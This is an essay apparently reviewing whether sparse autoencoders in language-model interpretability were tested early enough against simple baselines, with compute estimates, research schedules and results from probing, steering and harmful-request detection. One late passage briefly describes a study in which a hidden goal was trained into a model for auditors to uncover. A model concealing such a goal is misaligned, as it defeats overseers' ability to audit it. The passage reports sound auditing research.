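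A pair of researchers could have worked in the same way in 2023. MATS advertised a training phase for Nanda's group from 20 November to 22 December of that year, with two weeks of learning followed by a two-week research sprint in pairs. MATS later confirmed in a retrospective that it took place. Everything needed for a small version of the protocol was available by the time of this training phase.

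Such projects also take little of a senior researcher's time. *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* describes a later round in which pairs spend 12 weeks writing a paper and meet Nanda for an hour and a half each week, which adds up to 18 hours of his time per paper.

### What the dictionaries would have cost

A dictionary with M latents, trained on activations of *d* numbers each, has two weight matrices with *d*M entries apiece. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so T tokens take about

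C ≈ 12 d M T

operations. For Pythia-410M, *d* is 1,024. A dictionary with 16,384 latents, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. A graphics processor sustaining 50 trillion operations a second, well below the peak of the best ones in 2023, would finish in a little over an hour. Running the model to produce the activations would take a few hours more. This fits what Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2023, that their method used "orders of magnitude less compute" than training the models they studied.

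Llama-2-7b, a capable model, has activations four times as long as Pythia's. If its dictionaries also had eight times as many latents and trained on eight times as many tokens, each would take 256 times as much computation as Pythia's.

The best-documented large project is DeepMind's Gemma Scope, the public collection that Kantamneni and colleagues used. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda estimated that it took about as much compute as GPT-3, which was almost five times the actual amount. The technical report, *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), gives the amount as "over 20%" of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), gives it as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models that the collection covers. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and training Gemma 2 9B about 4.4 × 10²³, so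 both percentages come to roughly 6.5 × 10²² operations. Nanda's figure for storage was about right, since the team saved around 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is slightly more than a petabyte).

Most of this computing went into covering every layer and sublayer of two models. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. A test needs far fewer. After a first scan of the available autoencoders, Kantamneni and colleagues got most of their main results on Gemma 2 from three of them, all at one layer. By the formula above, training those three took about 1% of the project's computing.

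Lieberum and colleagues also report that training a dictionary with about 131,000 latents on 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on eight billion tokens takes about 24 hours. A dictionary of the same size for Llama 2 would take about 28 hours, because Llama 2's activation vectors are slightly longer than Gemma's.

A small team might have found it harder to store and read the data than to find the chips. Eight billion activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and training one dictionary without waiting for data means reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. DeepMind built a system of shared servers for this. A team can avoid the storage by rerunning the model whenever it needs activations, but Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing them for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper.

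### Three schedules

The three schedules below are estimates for researchers who already know how to train probes and run language models. All three start at the beginning of December 2023, and the third is much less certain than the others.

| | Quick check | Study of several months | Full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 2 people | 2 people and a part-time supervisor | 5 people, plus participants for the discovery task |
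| Models | Pythia-410M | Pythia-410M and one layer of Llama 2 | Pythia-410M and three layers of Llama 2 |
| Tasks | Classification and removal | Classification, removal and steering | All four |
| Datasets | 3 or 4 | About 40 | About 40 |
| New dictionaries | Up to 10 small ones | About 20 small ones | About 54 large ones |
| Work | 2 person-months | 10 person-months | 43 person-months |
| Finished by | Mid-January 2024 | End of April 2024 | End of July 2024 |

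In the quick check, the pair spends the first week on data and baselines. In the second, they test the public Pythia dictionaries and train replacements for any that fail. They score the latents in the third week, then use the fourth to rerun anything suspicious and write up the results. The end date allows for a holiday break. The quick check can't produce a pass because the protocol requires success on both models, but it can show whether a longer study is worth running and which parts of the test don't work.

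The second schedule allows about as much time as Kantamneni and colleagues took, but it covers fewer datasets because the pair also has to train its own dictionaries. For Llama 2, the pair trains small dictionaries, with 16,384 latents, on one middle layer's activations over a billion tokens. Each takes only about four times as much computing as its Pythia counterpart, although running Llama 2 to get the activations takes longer. The results might still be inconclusive if such small dictionaries fail the quality checks.

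The full test needs dictionaries good enough that a failure would count against the method. Three layers, three levels of sparsity and three random starting points make 27 dictionaries, and allowing another 27 for failed runs brings the total to 54. At 28 hours each on eight chips, training them all would take about nine weeks, or about 16 days on 32 chips. The training would use less than 5% of Gemma Scope's computing. The activations would take up about 360 tebibytes, less than 2% of what DeepMind stored.

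So the chips would account for only a small part of the eight months. The schedule allows five months to get good dictionaries, mostly for working out how to train them. In its spring 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team complained that improving autoencoders on language models was slow. It tried to speed this up with toy models, but one kind proved hard to build and another was too simple to be informative. Anthropic published its results on Claude 3 Sonnet seven months after its first paper, and Gemma Scope came out on 31 July 2024, nine months after Anthropic's first paper. Both teams did much more than this test requires, but they also had more people and better equipment than most groups.

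Making the test fair could take extra time too. When Smith and colleagues got disappointing results on harmful requests, they suspected that their autoencoders had missed things specific to chat, because none of the training text came from real conversations with the model. They retrained some from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both approaches helped and neither was clearly better, so they used fine-tuning, which takes less compute. A team testing Llama 2's chat version would probably have had the same problem.

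The discovery task adds 60 attempts, 30 with latents and 30 without. If each takes one person eight hours, the total is 480 hours, or about three person-months. The team also has to recruit the participants and give half of them a convenient way to browse the latents.

If good dictionaries had taken ten months instead of five, the full test would have finished at the end of December 2024. That would have been a long time to wait before making a large investment, but still earlier than the broad comparisons researchers ran.

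### What could have run beside exploration

Very little of this work would have delayed exploration. Choosing datasets, training probes, computing class means, running LEACE and setting the margins for success don't require a dictionary. One group could have done this while others looked for interesting latents. The baseline results would have been useful even if nobody had finished a dictionary. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes detected harmful requests, and they now expect them to be a practical, low-compute way to monitor models.

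The latents can't be scored until a dictionary passes its quality checks. The discovery task comes later still, because people can't search through latents nobody has described. The tests on a capable model can't start until the large dictionaries are ready, and those take up most of the third schedule.

Once the team has built a test, it can rerun that test on each new dictionary. Exploration produces better training methods, and the test shows whether they help with anything practical. When Smith and colleagues designed their own comparison, they reasoned that even if autoencoders did worse, the task would let them measure later progress. They also pointed out that other researchers had already made one unlearning experiment part of a shared benchmark.

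The protocol would have delayed large investments, such as a company training hundreds of dictionaries or moving most of its interpretability team onto the method.

### DeepMind's two-week limit

DeepMind's interpretability team later adopted a much shorter limit for its own exploratory work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers set a time limit in advance, aiming for two weeks. They follow their curiosity during that time but stop every few days to ask whether they have found anything. At the end, they look for a proxy task that can confirm what they think they have learned, ideally with help from someone outside the project. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, again with a set limit.

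Researchers can design a task after exploring, to fit what they found. For example, one team found latents that track whether a model can recall facts about something, then used those latents to steer the model. The model began inventing answers about things it didn't know, or refusing to answer simple questions about things it did know. This confirmed, without a large study, that the latents affected the model's behaviour.

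A strict two-week limit could have ended work on sparse autoencoders almost as soon as it began. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported on their project in December 2022. With one two-week extension, it would have stopped in January 2023, long before the convincing results of autumn 2023, unless its success on artificial data had counted as confirmation.

But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lets people treat the limit as a date to check in, and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. They can also keep the same problem and try a new approach every two weeks. The team accepts that some work, such as designing new model architectures, needs longer. One commenter suggested that researchers should also be allowed to continue without a task if they can explain why one is hard to find and why the work is still worthwhile. Someone replied that this was reasonable but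 "a high bar". Sharkey and his colleagues might have cleared it with their results on artificial data.

A more basic objection is that nobody can schedule an important discovery. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) responds to the DeepMind post with the story of Galileo's telescope. Galileo heard about the Dutch spyglass in June 1609, built his own within days and soon increased its magnification from three times to twenty. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and found moons around Jupiter. Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, thinks that AI offers a similar chance to study what thinking is, and that researchers should take it even if the answers have no obvious application.

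Bau's Galileo example is a good argument for letting people explore, but a less convincing one for putting off tests. Before turning his telescope to the sky, Galileo had shown the Venetian Senate that it beat the naked eye on a practical task, spotting ships hours earlier. A commenter also objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he hoped to settle a dispute about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed and added some of this context to his essay.

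In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda said that a method that will be useful in two years is probably doing something useful now, so losing to simple baselines is "somewhat concerning". He called this a view about the philosophy of science that others may reasonably reject. The protocol's schedules are a compromise between these positions, since even the quick check allows twice as long as DeepMind's two weeks, and failing it wouldn't end exploratory work.

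### The delay compared with the actual wait

Researchers did run some comparisons in 2024. That spring, Google DeepMind's team made steering directions from latents, which sometimes worked better than existing ones, but in other cases the team struggled to make them work. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only five earlier studies on practical tasks, all from 2024. Autoencoders had helped in three of them. Those three each examined a single example in detail, and their baselines varied in quality.

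Kantamneni and colleagues published their broad comparison sixteen months after October 2023, and DeepMind published its test on harmful requests a month later. The quick check would have finished about fourteen months before DeepMind's result, the longer study eleven months before it and the full test eight months before.

A single early study might not have changed many minds. Smith and colleagues say their own probing results weren't enough to make them change direction, and that negative results from other groups on probing, unlearning and steering also influenced them. Five studies on the second schedule would have taken about 50 person-months in total, but separate groups could have run them at the same time and still finished by the end of April 2024.

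How much is lost by waiting depends on whether the method works. Suppose it does, and that 50 researchers (an invented number, for illustration) would have worked mainly on sparse autoencoders. Under the second schedule, their large-scale work starts five months late. They spend those months on their next-best projects, so the immediate loss is the difference between what they achieve there and what they would have achieved with autoencoders. Exploration also continues during the delay, so some of the later work goes faster.

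The loss could be larger if very powerful AI arrives on a date that doesn't depend on interpretability. Every later stage would then start up to five months late, and the field would lose that much work just before the date, when its tools would have been at their best. People who expected autoencoders to transform the field and powerful AI to arrive soon had the strongest reason not to wait.

Suppose the method doesn't work well enough to justify the investment, and a study on the second schedule shows this by the end of April 2024. If half of the 50 researchers then move to other projects, they gain 25 × 11 = 275 person-months for other work before March 2025. If only five move, they gain 55, which is still more than the roughly ten person-months the study takes.

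These figures overstate the waste, because work on a disappointing method can still produce something useful. Gemma Scope is the clearest example. Lieberum and colleagues released it while listing the validation of sparse autoencoders as an open problem, so the large investment came before the test. But its public dictionaries probably saved Kantamneni and colleagues months of work.

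## What the downstream tests found when they were run

Researchers began testing sparse autoencoders on practical tasks while the large investment was still under way. The first detailed test appeared in March 2024, about five months after Bricken and colleagues' paper and four months before Gemma Scope. The latents did well in that test. Over the next year, other teams ran larger comparisons with stronger baselines, and the latents did worse than the baselines in most of them.

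### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier got the profession right only 61.9% of the time when tested on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, so it had mostly learned to recognise gender.

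To correct this, the researchers found 67 latents that strongly affected the classifier's answers and read texts on which each one was active. They switched off the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession, such as latents that promoted words associated with women. In a second version, they then retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies. The last column below gives each classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups (male nurses, for example) it classified least accurately.

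| Method | Correct profession | Answers matching gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Matching activations to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Switching off 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Switching off 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Switching off 55 latents, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Training on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

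Switching off latents worked much better than switching off neurons, even though the neuron method had an unfair advantage. Hardly any neurons were readable, so the researchers used labelled biographies of female professors and male nurses to choose which ones to switch off. The latent method came close to a classifier trained on balanced data without using those labels. But the comparison left out the easiest fix, deleting gendered words from the biographies.

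*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post from early 2025, added that baseline. Its author removed pronouns and titles that indicate gender, then trained an ordinary probe on the biased biographies. The probe was right 93.7% of the time overall and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as the latents with retraining. The comparison is imperfect because this probe used layer 1 of the model, while Marks and colleagues had used layer 4, where deleting the words gave only 86.5%. Still, someone who wanted a fair classifier could use layer 1.

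The post also helps explain why the latents worked. Ten of the 55 came from the start of the model, before it has combined information from different words. Switching off only those ten gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were switched off. Much of the benefit therefore came from latents that could do little more than recognise individual words.

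One commenter who accepted the criticism worried that the latent method might fail wherever deleting words would fail. The commenter also pointed out that latents have an advantage because they can reveal a misleading cue nobody has noticed. To delete gendered words, someone must already know that gender is the problem.

The post's results date from December 2024, nine months after the original experiment. The baseline needed no autoencoder or new technique, so the delay had little to do with difficulty.

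### Swapping names in a sentence

In May 2024, Makelov and colleagues tested how well latents could control GPT-2 Small on the Alice-and-Bob task. They wanted to change one property of a sentence, such as the recipient's name or the order of the names, without changing the others. Their baseline was the directions they had computed from average activations, one for each name and each order.

It would have been unfair to require a single latent for "Bob", since an autoencoder might divide the same information in another way. So the researchers took the activations x of the original sentence and the activations x* of a sentence with the desired change. They then looked for a few latents to remove (the set R) and a few to add (the set A) that would make this distance as small as possible:

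‖x − Σ_{i∈R} zᵢdᵢ + Σ_{j∈A} z*ⱼdⱼ − x*‖²

Here z and z* are the latents' values in the two sentences, and d is each latent's direction. In the main comparison, R and A together could contain only two latents. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same next word as it did when the researchers gave it x* in full.

An autoencoder could pass this test without separating anything. If it had a separate latent for every combination of names and order, exchanging one latent for another would replace the whole content of a sentence and so change the prediction. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the rebuilt activations each edit removed.

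Makelov and colleagues reported in their first version that latents were readable but controlled the model less well than the directions computed from averages. The version they published in 2025 is more favourable. Autoencoders of the original 2023 design were still markedly worse than this baseline, but two newer designs, TopK and the gated autoencoder, were competitive with it. The gated autoencoder computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. So part of what looked like a weakness of the whole method in May 2024 was a weakness of one design.

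The better result came under favourable conditions. The researchers had trained these autoencoders only on sentences of the same type as the test, and they set TopK to three active latents because they knew that three properties mattered. Autoencoders of the original design did even worse when trained on ordinary text, as they usually are. A control with random directions did much worse than the trained autoencoders, so the trained ones had learned something useful about the task.

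The team noticed that when two properties mattered and one was slightly stronger in the activations, the autoencoder tended to learn only the stronger one. It also tended to split a simple either-or property into many latents, some without a clear meaning. Both faults appeared in toy models too, which suggests they aren't specific to this task.

### Other tests from 2024

Kantamneni and colleagues list a few more results from 2024, which were mixed. When labelled examples were scarce, switching off latents was better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for search patterns. Latents also helped researchers identify undesirable things a preference model had learned, which is a model that scores answers by how much people would like them. But neurons separated geographical facts better than latents did, and holding chosen latents at fixed values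 removed knowledge about biological weapons less effectively than other unlearning methods.

In October 2024, Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic reported that classifiers built from latents slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. This was the most encouraging result for safety monitoring, but it came from a single dataset.

### Steering towards 500 concepts

*AxBench*, released in January 2025, tested far more concepts. For two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, it took 500 concepts from existing written descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. This should have helped the autoencoders, since each concept supposedly had its own latent.

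The other methods needed labelled examples. For each concept, the team used 144 responses, half with the concept and half without it. A language model wrote the ones with the concept. Each example cost less than $0.00006, so a full training set cost less than one cent. This weakens an important argument for autoencoders, that they don't need labels, because once someone can name a concept, a language model can produce examples of it for almost nothing.

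The detection test included deliberately difficult texts that used a related word in another sense. For a concept about river banks, such a text might mention a bank that lends money. A direction computed from class means was among the best detection methods, and the autoencoders were not competitive.

In the steering test, each method had to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for whether it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

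score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores 2 for fluency, 2 for following the instruction and 1 for the concept gets 1.5. If it left out the concept entirely, it would get 0, although an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A method therefore can't do well by leaving the model alone or by making it repeat the concept endlessly.

Telling the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only a new one from the *AxBench* team came close to these two. It learns a single direction for each concept from the labelled examples. Autoencoders did worse than class means at both detection and steering.

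Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders because it relied on descriptions of latents written by language models. A latent with the wrong description will steer the model towards the wrong thing. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled latents using posts that users had already tagged by topic, from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. They labelled a latent "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens in other posts.

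Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with enough posts and latents that appeared able to influence the model's output, then selected the 50 best matches between latents and tags. For each match, they tried twenty steering strengths on some instructions and scored the best one on others. With these latents, autoencoders performed almost as well as LoRA, the lightweight fine-tuning method that Casper had named as a baseline in 2024, but worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting is a somewhat unfair comparison because the model's developers trained it to follow instructions, but they accept that this makes little difference to someone who only wants the result.

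Jørgensen and Hansen's paper shows that badly labelled latents caused part of the poor result. It is weaker evidence that autoencoders steer well towards any concept a user might request, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the topics that their latents matched best, whereas *AxBench* started from a given list of concepts. Their procedure also needs labelled posts, so it loses the advantage of working without labels.

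### Probing 113 datasets in difficult conditions

A month after *AxBench*, Kantamneni and colleagues published the broadest test of classification. They expected latents to help mainly when training data were poor, because choosing among a small number of meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns.

The tests used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. Some questions were easy, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Others were much harder, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one statement follows from another. The baselines were logistic regression (the usual linear probe), regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks. All used the original activations of Gemma 2 9B.

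The main measure was how much a practitioner would gain by having latents available as one more option. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the latent probes added:

gain = test score of the best method with latents available − test score of the best method without them

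Adding probes on sparse autoencoder latents to a practitioner's options can lower the test score. Suppose a latent probe scores 0.91 on validation data and the best baseline scores 0.90, so the practitioner chooses the latent probe. If it then scores 0.89 on the test while the baseline scores 0.90, the extra option has lowered the result by 0.01. With plentiful, balanced data, this procedure chose latent probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average gain from adding them as an option was slightly negative.

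The four difficult conditions were:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Unbalanced classes:** between 5% and 95% of the examples were positive.
- **Wrong labels:** the researchers flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data:** the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

Latents gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, at any amount of data, imbalance or label error. The procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets in some of these settings, so they had many chances to improve the results. Validation scores are unreliable when labels are wrong or data has shifted, so the researchers compared one latent probe directly with logistic regression. The latent probe often generalised worse on shifted data.

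The researchers examined one of these failures closely. A latent that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in English text almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the text into French, the AUROC dropped to 0.64. The latent wasn't active on the French phrase, and it responded more strongly to English than to any other language they tried. Someone reading only English examples would have given it a sensible but misleading description.

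The team tested whether the probes had failed because they used some irrelevant latents that a person could remove. They had a language model rank eight latents by relevance on each of three shifted datasets. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents weren't the main reason for the failure.

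### Early wins that disappeared

Some of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments looked promising until the team improved the baseline. The clearest case began with Anthropic's result on biology. Anthropic had taken each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni's team had used the activations on the last token. With the last-token method, latents had beaten the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. When the team tested Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share rose to 19.6%.

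Anthropic had treated its baseline the same way, taking the highest value of each entry in the original activations, which was unfair to the baseline. In the toy layer from the first section, suppose one token contains B with strength 2, so its activations are (−1.2, 1.6), and another contains A with strength 1, so its activations are (1, 0). The highest values of the latents are 0.8 for A and 1.8 for B, so both concepts can still be identified. The highest values of the original entries are (1, 1.6), which matches neither token and omits the −1.2 that helped to identify B.

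A better baseline learns which tokens to look at. Kantamneni and colleagues gave each token t a weight aₜ and added up the weighted scores:

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The learned direction q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe detects there. Adding this probe as a baseline reduced the share of datasets on which latents performed best from 19.6% to 8.7%.

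Latents also seemed good at finding mistakes in datasets. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known grammar test, including many labelled as grammatical. The researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels. But the researchers also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where an ordinary probe disagreed with the labels.

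Another latent mainly responded to full stops, but it could distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people because ChatGPT's texts in this dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human texts more often ended with a space. The researchers later found that they could have discovered this difference by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

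The autoencoder still had some advantages over the baseline. On the grammar sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the ordinary probe, which was trained on those labels, whereas the autoencoder was trained without them. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that existing tools for browsing latents make this kind of investigation easier. So in these cases the autoencoder saved effort, but it didn't reveal anything that the simpler method couldn't.

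To test whether the method was improving, they also compared eight autoencoder designs from October 2023 to December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at classification, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing sparse autoencoders on a task that matters directly for safety, detecting when a user asks a chat model for help with something harmful, even if the user disguises the request. They hoped to beat a linear probe, but would also have been encouraged by a method that came close and worked differently.

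The probe experiments used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. These included plainly harmful requests, plainly harmless ones, harmful ones in disguise, and harmless ones that looked dangerous. The out-of-distribution examples came from other datasets and used kinds of disguise that did not appear in the training data.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. A probe that used a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Five or more latents closed most of the gap, and a probe with about 20 fitted the training data and did well on similar examples. But it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution data, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had predicted.

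To check whether the autoencoder was losing information, they trained a linear probe on its rebuilt activations. On familiar data, this probe scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations, but on out-of-distribution data it scored 0.048 lower. Fine-tuning the autoencoder on chat data reduced that second difference to 0.039. A test on familiar data alone would have shown almost none of the loss.

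Lost information probably wasn't the only cause. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case it would be hard to represent with a few latents, even in a perfect autoencoder. An autoencoder may also represent misleading cues as clearly as the real signs of harm, so a probe limited to a few latents could rely on those cues instead. Smith and colleagues thought several of these explanations were partly true.

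The linear probe was nearly perfect on this task, so latents could at best have tied with it. The result still shows that the obvious method was good enough and that the expected advantage of latents on unfamiliar data didn't appear. It can't show how latents would compare on a task where linear probes fail.

Latents did help to prepare the data. One latent distinguished harmless from harmful requests by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. The correction presumably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores somewhat understate the autoencoder's contribution.

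The team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority because of the whole pattern of results. Any single failure might mean that the task was unsuitable, but if autoencoders were a major advance, good examples of them beating a baseline shouldn't have been so hard to find. The successes with clear comparisons mostly involved narrow tasks and simple concepts, such as regular expressions. Smith and colleagues concluded that autoencoders were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so, and speculated that the field had over-invested in them.

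The researchers didn't recommend abandoning the method. They wanted less effort spent on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, and more on understanding why autoencoders failed at practical tasks. They were also encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, a newer design that substantially reduced feature absorption. They themselves planned to work on other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason step by step before answering.

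### Finding things nobody had specified

All the large tests measured how well latents could detect a concept chosen in advance or steer towards it. Autoencoders looked better when researchers didn't know beforehand which concepts to look for.

In a 2025 study, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked others to find it. Latents helped the investigators discover the goal, but so did semantic search, which looks for passages in the training data with a similar meaning, even if the wording differs. Semantic search is much simpler, but it requires the training data, which outside investigators often don't have. Latents could therefore still be valuable when only the model is available.

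Researchers have also used autoencoders to study collections of text rather than language models. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. Suppose a researcher has thousands of news headlines and knows how many readers each attracted. A language model turns every headline into a list of numbers, and an autoencoder trained on these lists produces latents. The researcher selects the latents that best predict readership, and a language model describes each latent by comparing headlines that activate it with headlines that don't. The descriptions are hypotheses about what attracts readers.

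Latents from headlines included one for protests and one for how-to questions or instructions. In speeches to the US Congress, where the aim was to predict the speaker's party, one latent responded to complaints that Congress was failing to act. A traditional study would have started with a hypothesis, such as that negative headlines attract more readers, and tested only that. It also matters less here whether the latents match the model's own computation, because the researcher wants to learn about headlines and can test each hypothesis separately.

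Peng and colleagues think results on autoencoders seemed to conflict because autoencoders are good for discovering unknown concepts but not for acting on known ones. Detection, steering and unlearning all start with a concept that someone has already specified. Researchers find concepts that nobody specified when they generate hypotheses or study what a model represents while it writes a poem or adds two numbers.

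They give reasons to expect this. When the concept is known, probes are hard to beat because latents lose some of the information that a probe can use, and prompts are hard to beat because developers train language models to follow them. But neither probes nor prompts can produce a list of candidate concepts, which an autoencoder does.

The distinction is useful, but it doesn't separate successes from failures as neatly as Peng and colleagues claim. The regular-expression task involved a known concept, and latents still performed better. Newer autoencoders were also competitive at swapping known names in Makelov and colleagues' test. Semantic search and ordinary probes can also sometimes find things that nobody specified. Peng and Movva, who co-wrote the paper, have an interest in the outcome, since Movva led the work on generating hypotheses, which is one of the two main successes.

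Even so, most of the evidence fits a weaker version of their claim. Simpler methods are usually at least as good as autoencoders when someone can name a concept and get examples of it. Autoencoders have their best chance of doing better when the concept can't be named or examples aren't available.

### Comparisons from 2026

Later results haven't changed this much. CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether a method can control the language of a model's reply while keeping the reply relevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues report its results for Llama 3.1 8B in their October 2026 survey. Adding the difference between class means to the original activations scored 84.5. When the difference was computed from latents, the score was 42.3.

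That is a large gap on a task with a known concept, though the autoencoder may not be responsible for all of it. The two methods used different layers, partly because autoencoders weren't available for every layer. The result still shows which complete procedure worked better, which is most of what a practitioner choosing between them would need to know.

Lamsiyah and colleagues think many disagreements about autoencoders come from differences of this kind. In one sentiment-detection experiment, editing latents raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt wording and by only 3 points with another. In a second experiment, researchers edited latents to help a model recover from misleading documents, but they used the correct answer to choose the edits. This showed that the right edit existed, but not that the model could find it unaided.

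Results also depend on how latents are used. Permanently strengthening latents associated with refusing requests can damage a model's other abilities. Later systems check each request and intervene only if it calls for a change. Some of these systems improve on earlier results in unlearning, but the improvement might come from the check rather than the latents. To find out, Lamsiyah and colleagues propose combining the same autoencoders with different ways of choosing latents and deciding when to intervene, and giving the baselines equal labels and tuning.

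Their practical advice is close to Peng and colleagues' position. Someone who wants to predict a known property should start with a well-tuned probe, and someone who wants to control a model should try simple directions in its activations before training an autoencoder. An autoencoder makes more sense when researchers can reuse one set of latents for many questions, since they only have to train it once. Most of the tests described here scored each task separately, so their results don't reflect this advantage.

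## Whether an early test could have been trusted

A team testing sparse autoencoders in early 2024 would have had cruder dictionaries and less experience than the teams that tested them a year later. Its test could have produced a false failure, where latents did worse than the baselines even though the method was worth a large research effort, or a false success, where latents passed even though the method wasn't worth that effort.

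### Crude dictionaries

A badly trained autoencoder can easily make the method fail a test it could otherwise pass. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge probably had a badly trained one in 2022. Makelov and colleagues' name-swapping test would also have been misleading in 2023, because that year's autoencoder design did much worse on it than two later designs. Training data also matter. Smith and colleagues closed about half the gap between latents and linear probes in detecting harmful requests by fine-tuning their autoencoders on chat data.

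Most other results suggest that waiting for better autoencoders would have changed little. Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in classification across eight designs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites two more studies that fit this pattern. The study that introduced SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for autoencoders, found that lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity doesn't reliably improve scores on tasks such as detecting concepts. In the other, rescaling the activations made latents better for probing but reconstruction worse.

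The 2023 design has an advantage over some of its successors, such as TopK autoencoders. In many language models, a few entries of the activations are enormous, so most of the variance lies along a single direction. An autoencoder can rebuild a strength of 10 along this direction with one latent that points along it and has an activity of 10. It can also use two latents that point 60 degrees to either side, each with an activity of 10, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the size of the activities, so different training runs end up with different combinations. The L1 penalty in the 2023 design is 10 for the single latent and 20 for the pair, so it favours the single latent.

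To measure the effect, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much worse the model performs without them. With TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 latents had no close match in a second training run. With the older design, at least 95% of the top 50 had a match in each of the eight models they compared. A 2023 team that chose latents by importance would therefore have had more repeatable results than a team using TopK.

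The same enormous entries can make a poor dictionary look excellent. If one direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

share of the remaining variance missed ≈ share of all variance missed / (1 − w)

When a single direction holds 99% of the variance, an autoencoder that misses only 0.2% of the total misses 20% of everything outside that direction. Delisle and Tan found a more extreme case in Qwen 2.5 7B, where an autoencoder explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of what lay outside the dominant direction. A team that judged autoencoders by variance explained could therefore have tested a bad one and blamed sparse autoencoders in general for the result. The protocol checks the model's perplexity instead, which is safer.

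### Marks's objection and Nanda's reply

A better dictionary wouldn't help if the task measured the wrong thing. Marks made this point when he told Nanda that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat an ordinary probe. He thought classifiers might generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, but found the arguments for this fairly weak. He therefore thought the failure showed a general limit of interpretability, in a setting where there had never been a strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

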